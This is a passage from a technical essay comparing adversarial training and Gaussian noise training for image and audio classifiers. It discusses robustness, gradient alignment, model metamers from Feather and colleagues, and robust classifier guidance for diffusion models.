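These results do not show that robustness requires a model of the data. One arbitrary photograph per class contains little information about what dogs or ships have in common, yet using it as the target raised the ResNet's robustness from 0 to 46.6 per cent. This target changes only gradually from one image to the next, so much of its benefit may come from smoother gradients. A control experiment could use a fixed pattern of static for each class. If that also worked, recognisable content would be unnecessary for robustness, at least in the ResNet. Content seems to matter for the transformer, because only the score target made it substantially robust.

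If smoothness causes both robustness and alignment, we would also expect that each could produce the other. Still, the experiment links the two training methods more closely, because a network that imitates the ideal gradient of noise training gains much of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

### One target or two?

Adversarial training has something like a target distribution once it has settled. One can treat it as a game in which the adversary moves every image within the budget to raise the loss, and the network changes its probabilities to lower it. If the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better, the network must be the ideal classifier for the moved images. Its gradient is then a difference of scores, as in noise training, but the scores are those of the moved images instead of the blurred ones.

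The two-Gaussian example has such an equilibrium. The original means are ±(1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. Noise of σ = 0.5 keeps the means and raises the variances to 1.25 and 0.26. An L2 adversary with the matching budget of 0.28 keeps the variances and moves the means to about ±(0.80, 0.008). In both cases the ideal log odds are

2 (0.80 x₁ + 0.77 x₂)

In this case, the two methods reach the same classifier, with the same gradient and confidence at every point, although the distributions behind it are quite different. Any density computed from the classifier's scores could match at most one of those distributions, so the classifier can't be a model of both.

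For photographs, even the ideal classifiers for the two methods probably differ. If images of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, which seems likely at the usual budgets, a flexible enough network can be almost certain of the right class everywhere within ε of each image. Its adversarial loss is then close to zero, and that loss doesn't constrain the network farther away. The ideal loss gradient near each image is also close to zero, so it shows no recognisable picture. Gaussian noise, by contrast, always makes the classes overlap, so noise training has a single ideal classifier, whose gradient depends on image content.

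The recognisable gradients of adversarially trained networks must then depend on which of many nearly perfect classifiers the training produces. Limited capacity could favour the smoother ones, as could the kind of selection Lunk and colleagues proved for two-layer networks. The ideal classifier is enough to predict aligned gradients for noise training, but not for adversarial training on well-separated classes.

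## When does one method work and the other not?

In theory, noise training leads more directly to aligned gradients, because its ideal classifier has them and the ideal adversarially trained classifier may not. Yet in several direct comparisons, adversarial training produced better-aligned gradients. Whether this means the two methods work through different mechanisms depends on what else differed in the comparisons, such as training strength, the norm, or the images used to compute the gradients.

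### Metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) compared random and adversarial perturbations using human observers. They built model metamers, which are images or sounds that produce nearly the same activations at some stage of a network as a natural image or sound.

To make a metamer of a photograph, they went through these steps:

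1. Run the photograph through the network and record the activations A at the chosen stage.
2. Start a new image as mid-grey with faint Gaussian static.
3. Compute the new image's activations A′ at the same stage, and change its pixels along the gradient that reduces ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat for 24,000 steps. A step can cover an L2 distance of at most 1 at the start, and this limit halves every 3,000 steps.

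A metamer was kept only if its activations matched the photograph's much better than the activations of two random images matched each other, and the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

People then saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell to nearly that level for metamers from the latest stages of ordinary networks. Many of those metamers looked like static, although the networks classified them as reliably as the original photographs.

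Feather and colleagues tested three adversarially trained ResNet-50s and two adversarially trained AlexNets (an older, smaller design), with 20 participants for each architecture. All five produced considerably more recognisable metamers than the ordinary network of the same design (F(1,19) > 104.61, P < 0.0001). The F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the variation among participants, and would be around 1 if training made no difference. Networks trained on random perturbations of the same size did not show this benefit, and their metamers were less recognisable than those of their adversarially trained counterparts (F(1,19) > 121.38, P < 0.0001).

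Adversarial training also did more than reduce fine-grained noise. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty while generating metamers from an ordinary AlexNet, the metamers became easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than those from the adversarially trained network. Even the best late-stage metamers were harder to recognise than photographs.

Networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results. These networks first convert the sound wave into a cochleagram, a map of sound energy by frequency and time. Feather and colleagues perturbed either the wave or the cochleagram. Adversarial training beat random perturbations by a wide margin when they perturbed the cochleagram (F(1,19) above 145.07, P below 0.0001), and by a smaller but still significant margin when they perturbed the wave (F(1,19) above 4.76, P below 0.0444).

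Adversarial training on waves beat ordinary training in four of five cases. The exception was a ResNet with an L2 budget of 1, although a budget of 0.5 helped the same architecture. The training may have been too strong, since Srinivas and colleagues saw alignment rise and then fall as training strength increased, but a single network is weak evidence for this.

### How strong was the random control?

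For the L2 control, Feather and colleagues added a random vector of length 3 to each training image, drawn anew each time the image appeared. For the L-infinity control, they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8/255, which picks a corner of the allowed cube. In both cases, they then clipped the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

The L2 control amounts to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0077. Kaur and colleagues generated images with networks trained on noise 32 to 129 times as strong. The L-infinity control is stronger, with a standard deviation of 0.031 per pixel, but their noise was still 8 to 32 times as strong.

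To first order, an L2 adversary's perturbation of these images typically changes the loss 388 times as much as a random perturbation of the same length, which is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. This factor is 200 for the sound waves and 287 for the cochleagrams, which contain fewer numbers than the images. For L-infinity perturbations of the images, the factor is about 310 if the gradient's entries resemble Gaussian noise.

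The networks' accuracy, in per cent, confirms that the random perturbations had little effect. These figures are for inputs without perturbations.

| Network and perturbation | Ordinary | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, L2 length of 3 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 41.9 |
| AlexNet, L-infinity size of 8/255 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 29.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 length of 3 | 76.1 | 76.6 | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity size of 8/255 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 47.9 |
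| Hearing ResNet, wave, L2 length of 1 | 86.8 | 85.9 | 70.5 |
| Hearing ResNet, cochleagram, L2 length of 1 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 71.4 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 15 to 28 percentage points, while random perturbations lowered it by at most about 3. The smoothed ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 0.5 classified 57 per cent of photographs correctly, close to the 57.9 per cent for the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3. Matching the two methods by accuracy would therefore take about 65 times as much noise as the L2 control used.

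People would hardly notice so little noise either. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* tested how well people recognise randomly perturbed pictures and put the perceptual threshold at an L2 length of about 30, ten times that of the L2 control.

The control shows that training on slightly altered images is not enough, and that the direction of the alteration matters at a given size. But a difference in strength is enough to explain the gap, so the result doesn't count against a shared mechanism. A fairer test would generate metamers from networks trained with noise at σ = 0.25 to 1.0.

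### What metamers reveal about gradients

Even a fair test with metamers would measure something slightly different from gradient alignment, because metamers show which changes leave a network's response the same, while the gradient shows which affect it most.

The two are closely related when a stage is linear. Suppose the stage's activations are Wx, so that each row of the matrix W is the input gradient of one unit. Every step of the search adds some combination of these rows to the starting image x₀. The search therefore ends at

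x′ = Px + (I − P)x₀

where P projects onto the space that the rows span. The metamer keeps the part of the photograph within this space, and everything else is left over from the starting static.

The last stage of an ImageNet network has 1,000 class scores, so in the linear case its gradients span at most 1,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions. If that space were oriented randomly, it would contain only about 0.7 per cent of the photograph's squared length, and the metamer would look like static. A recognisable metamer requires gradients that together cover much of what makes the photograph recognisable. In a real network the gradients change as the image changes, so 24,000 steps can move the image in many more directions.

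Metamers can be recognisable even when the individual gradients are not. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that simply copies its input would pass their test, because every metamer would be a perfect copy of the photograph. Each unit's gradient would be a single bright pixel, which nobody would recognise as an object. Conversely, a single class score could have a dog-shaped gradient but respond to almost nothing else in the picture. Its metamers would be the starting static plus some multiple of that dog shape, whatever the rest of the photograph contained.

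Other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, but recognised more of those from adversarially trained ones. Across all the vision and hearing models, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Feather and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks are insensitive to differences in ways peculiar to each network, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

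This would happen if each ordinary network's gradients covered a different set of directions, depending partly on its random starting weights. Ordinary training leaves gradients perpendicular to the data nearly unchanged from their starting values, at least in simple networks. Heavy noise should suppress those gradients as well, but the control was too weak to test this.

### Equal robustness without equal recognition

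A comparison between two altered AlexNets avoids the problem of unequal strength, because the networks were about equally robust. Neither had adversarial training.

VOneAlexNet begins with a block modelled on the primary visual cortex. The block's fixed Gabor filters each respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation, and training adds Gaussian noise to their outputs. LowpassAlexNet blurs its internal feature maps before reducing their resolution, and adds no noise. The blurring prevents aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into false coarse ones when an image is sampled too sparsely.

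Feather and colleagues stopped training LowpassAlexNet early so that its accuracy (47.6 per cent) would match VOneAlexNet's (47.8 per cent). The two models did not differ significantly in robustness, and both were clearly more robust than an ordinary AlexNet. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's (F(1,19) = 71.7, P < 0.0001), mostly at intermediate stages.

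This is better evidence than the random control that noise can make a network robust without making it respond to what people recognise, but the networks differ in much more than noise. Preventing aliasing removes one way for fine static to register as a coarse pattern, so it could improve metamers whatever the training method. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019) found that reducing aliasing made the metamers of hearing networks more recognisable. Isolating the effect of noise would require a VOneAlexNet trained without it or a LowpassAlexNet trained with it.

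The noise in VOneAlexNet also differs from pixel noise because it is added to the filters' outputs, where it penalises the gradient. By the chain rule, the input gradient is the gradient at those outputs carried back through the filters, so the noise's effect on the input gradient depends on the filters. The noise hides patterns most when the filters pass them on weakly, whether or not those patterns matter to people. But perturbing an internal stage can work better than perturbing the input. In the hearing networks, adversarial perturbations of the cochleagram gave more recognisable metamers than perturbations of the sound wave.

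How the researchers sampled noise when generating the metamers may also have mattered. They drew one sample of internal noise when loading VOneAlexNet and used it for every metamer. In the painting experiment by Kaur and colleagues, every step had fresh noise, so any noise in the gradients tended to cancel over 300 steps. With a fixed sample, the same gradient noise can build up over the whole search. Repeating the metamer test with fresh noise at each step would show how much this contributed.

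Among adversarially trained networks, robustness was also a poor predictor of how recognisable a network's final-stage metamers were. Across 26 vision models, more robust networks had more recognisable metamers (rank correlation ρ = 0.73), but most of that correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not significant (P = 0.099).

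The evidence does not fully support Feather and colleagues' inference that something about the adversarial training procedure, rather than robustness itself, makes metamers recognisable. With 25 networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. A rank correlation also measures a steady rise or fall, whereas alignment rises and then falls as training gets stronger. And LowpassAlexNet's intermediate metamers improved without any adversarial training.

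The results rule out the simplest shared explanation, that robustness alone determines how recognisable a network's features are, but there could still be a common cause that also depends on the architecture.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A comparison on heavily noised images comes from Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. A classifier can steer each step of a diffusion model by adding the gradient

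s ∇log p(y|x, t)

where y is the wanted class, t indicates how noisy the current image is, and s sets the strength of the guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol had introduced this method in 2021 with a classifier trained on images at all noise levels. It is a form of noise training in which the network also receives the noise level as an input.

Kawar and colleagues found that this classifier's gradients highlighted objects poorly and contained a lot of static. They trained a new classifier of the same design on 128×128 ImageNet images. They added noise to each training image, then attacked the noisy image with an L2 budget of 0.5. The attack took up to seven steps but stopped once the classifier made a mistake, because full attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the network early in training. The new classifier's gradients showed objects more clearly and with less static.

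One of their reasons for expecting this was the argument about adding the same function to every class score. That argument doesn't apply here because adding such a function doesn't change the log-probability gradients that guidance uses, so the static must have another source.

Image quality improved only slightly. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. The table shows each classifier at the guidance strength that gave its best Fréchet distance.

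| Guidance | Precision | Recall | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Noise-trained and adversarially trained classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Noise training alone gave 96 per cent of the total improvement in Fréchet distance. The new classifier's lower recall comes from stronger guidance, since at guidance scale s = 1 it beat the old one on both precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53).

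The Fréchet distance is computed from a trained network's features, and static in the guidance might affect those features, so human judgements are a useful check. Raters compared 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same class and random seed. In 40.4 per cent of 5,018 answers, they preferred the image guided by the new classifier. They preferred the one guided by the old classifier in 32.4 per cent and had no preference in the rest.

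Image quality is also an indirect test of the gradients. The diffusion model already received the class label, so a perfect model would need no guidance. Guidance here partly makes up for the model's errors and partly pushes it towards more typical images of the class.

The ImageNet comparison used an existing noise-trained classifier, so differences in training other than the attack may have contributed to the result. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, Kawar and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves. The best Fréchet distances were 7.62 for noise training and 7.58 with the attack added, compared with 7.67 for no guidance. At a fixed guidance strength, the attack's norm also made little difference, with 7.60 for the best L2 budget and 7.61 for the best L-infinity budget. The CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence about which classifier had better gradients, because guidance had so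 little room to help.

The strength of the noise relative to the attack probably explains part of the improvement on ImageNet. Under the earlier matching rules, noise with standard deviation σ is equivalent to an attack with a budget between about 0.5σ and 3σ. When the noise in the mixed image has σ = 0.1, the matching budget is between 0.05 and 0.3, so the attack, with a budget of 0.5, is stronger. When σ is close to 1, the matching budget is between about 0.5 and 3, so the noise is at least as strong as the attack.

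If strength alone explained the difference, the attack should improve gradients mostly at low noise levels. At the lowest level, the original classifier's training is close to ordinary training, so we would expect its gradients to look like static. Kawar and colleagues showed at that level that their classifier was better at changing photographs into other classes. They also displayed gradients at several noise levels but did not score them, so it is unclear whether the advantage fades as the noise grows.

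The explanation also fits the painting experiment by Kaur and colleagues. Adding adversarial training to heavy noise made little visible difference there, although averaging could have hidden a larger difference.

### Static that noise training can leave behind

A simple calculation shows how noise training could leave static in the plain gradient that adversarial training would remove. Take a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which has d = 49,152 values, and a classifier with two classes. Suppose that the difference between its class scores is a useful function plus a tiny ripple for every pixel value xᵢ:

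Σᵢ a sin(xᵢ/ℓ), with a = 0.001 and ℓ = 0.002

With noise of σ = 0.5, each pixel moves across many ripples, so the ripples act like independent random numbers. Their sum has a standard deviation of a√(d/2), or about 0.16. This raises the expected loss by at most about 0.003, so noise training only very weakly favors removing the ripples.

The ripples nevertheless dominate the plain gradient. Each contributes a slope of up to a/ℓ = 0.5, and their combined gradient has a length of about 78. If the useful part of the gradient had a length of 5, the ripples would account for more than 99 per cent of the gradient's squared length.

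An L2 adversary with a budget of 0.5 can change every pixel value by 0.0023, which is enough to move the input much of the way up each ripple. These small gains can add up to a change of more than 25 in the score difference and turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one, so adversarial training would have to remove the ripples.

Averaging the gradient over noise of σ = 0.5 would also remove them, because the slopes cancel. A smoothed classifier could therefore have clean gradients even if a single run of the same network gives noisy ones. Adding fresh noise at every step has a similar effect. Diffusion models usually do this, which may be why the noise-trained classifier guided the model well even though its gradients looked poor.

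This would be a difference in mechanism. The small-noise formula suggests that noise training penalises all steep gradients, but heavy noise leaves the ripples unpenalised because they are much narrower than the noise. Training with heavy noise limits slopes averaged over a distance of about σ, while adversarial training also penalises slopes that change over much smaller distances.

It is unclear how much of this static real noise-trained networks contain, since both Smilkov and colleagues and Srinivas and colleagues found that noise training improved plain gradients. A direct test would compare a noise-trained network's plain and averaged gradients at the same noisy images, then repeat the comparison after adding adversarial training. If the ripples matter, adversarial training should improve the plain gradients much more than the averaged ones.

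### Where noise training should do better

There are also situations in which noise training should give better gradients than adversarial training, though the evidence for them is mostly theoretical.

The most practical case where the two methods differ is a heavily noised image. Kawar and colleagues argued that an existing adversarially trained classifier would not suit diffusion guidance, because it had not been trained on the noisy images that guidance requires it to classify, but they did not test one. Salman and colleagues provide some support, since they found that adversarial training without noise gave noticeably worse certified accuracy for smoothed classifiers. The noise-trained network probably has the advantage here because the gradient is computed at noisy images like those it was trained on, which may also put it at a disadvantage on clean images.

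Excessive strength can also harm adversarial training more abruptly than it harms noise training. In the two-Gaussian example, once the L2 budget exceeds 1.02, the best classifier's output no longer depends on the image, so its gradient is zero. No amount of noise has that effect.

Adversarial training can fail in the same way at a much smaller budget if the budget is set in the L-infinity norm. In the earlier example of a faint pattern spread over every pixel, an L-infinity budget of 0.0155 is enough to cancel the pattern in a 224 by 224 colour image. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, the best classifier still makes only about one error in 90,000 noisy images, and its gradient is exactly the pattern. Adversarial training with a moderate L2 budget would give the same gradient, so the failure comes from the L-infinity norm and not from adversarial training in general.

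The two methods could differ on well-separated classes in a way that neither strength nor norm explains. There, the loss gradient of an ideal adversarially trained network nearly vanishes around each image, while the loss gradient of an ideal noise-trained network still depends on image content.

Current networks are far from that point. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still misclassified about a quarter of attacked images. As robust networks improve, one could check whether their gradients become less recognisable while those of noise-trained networks do not.
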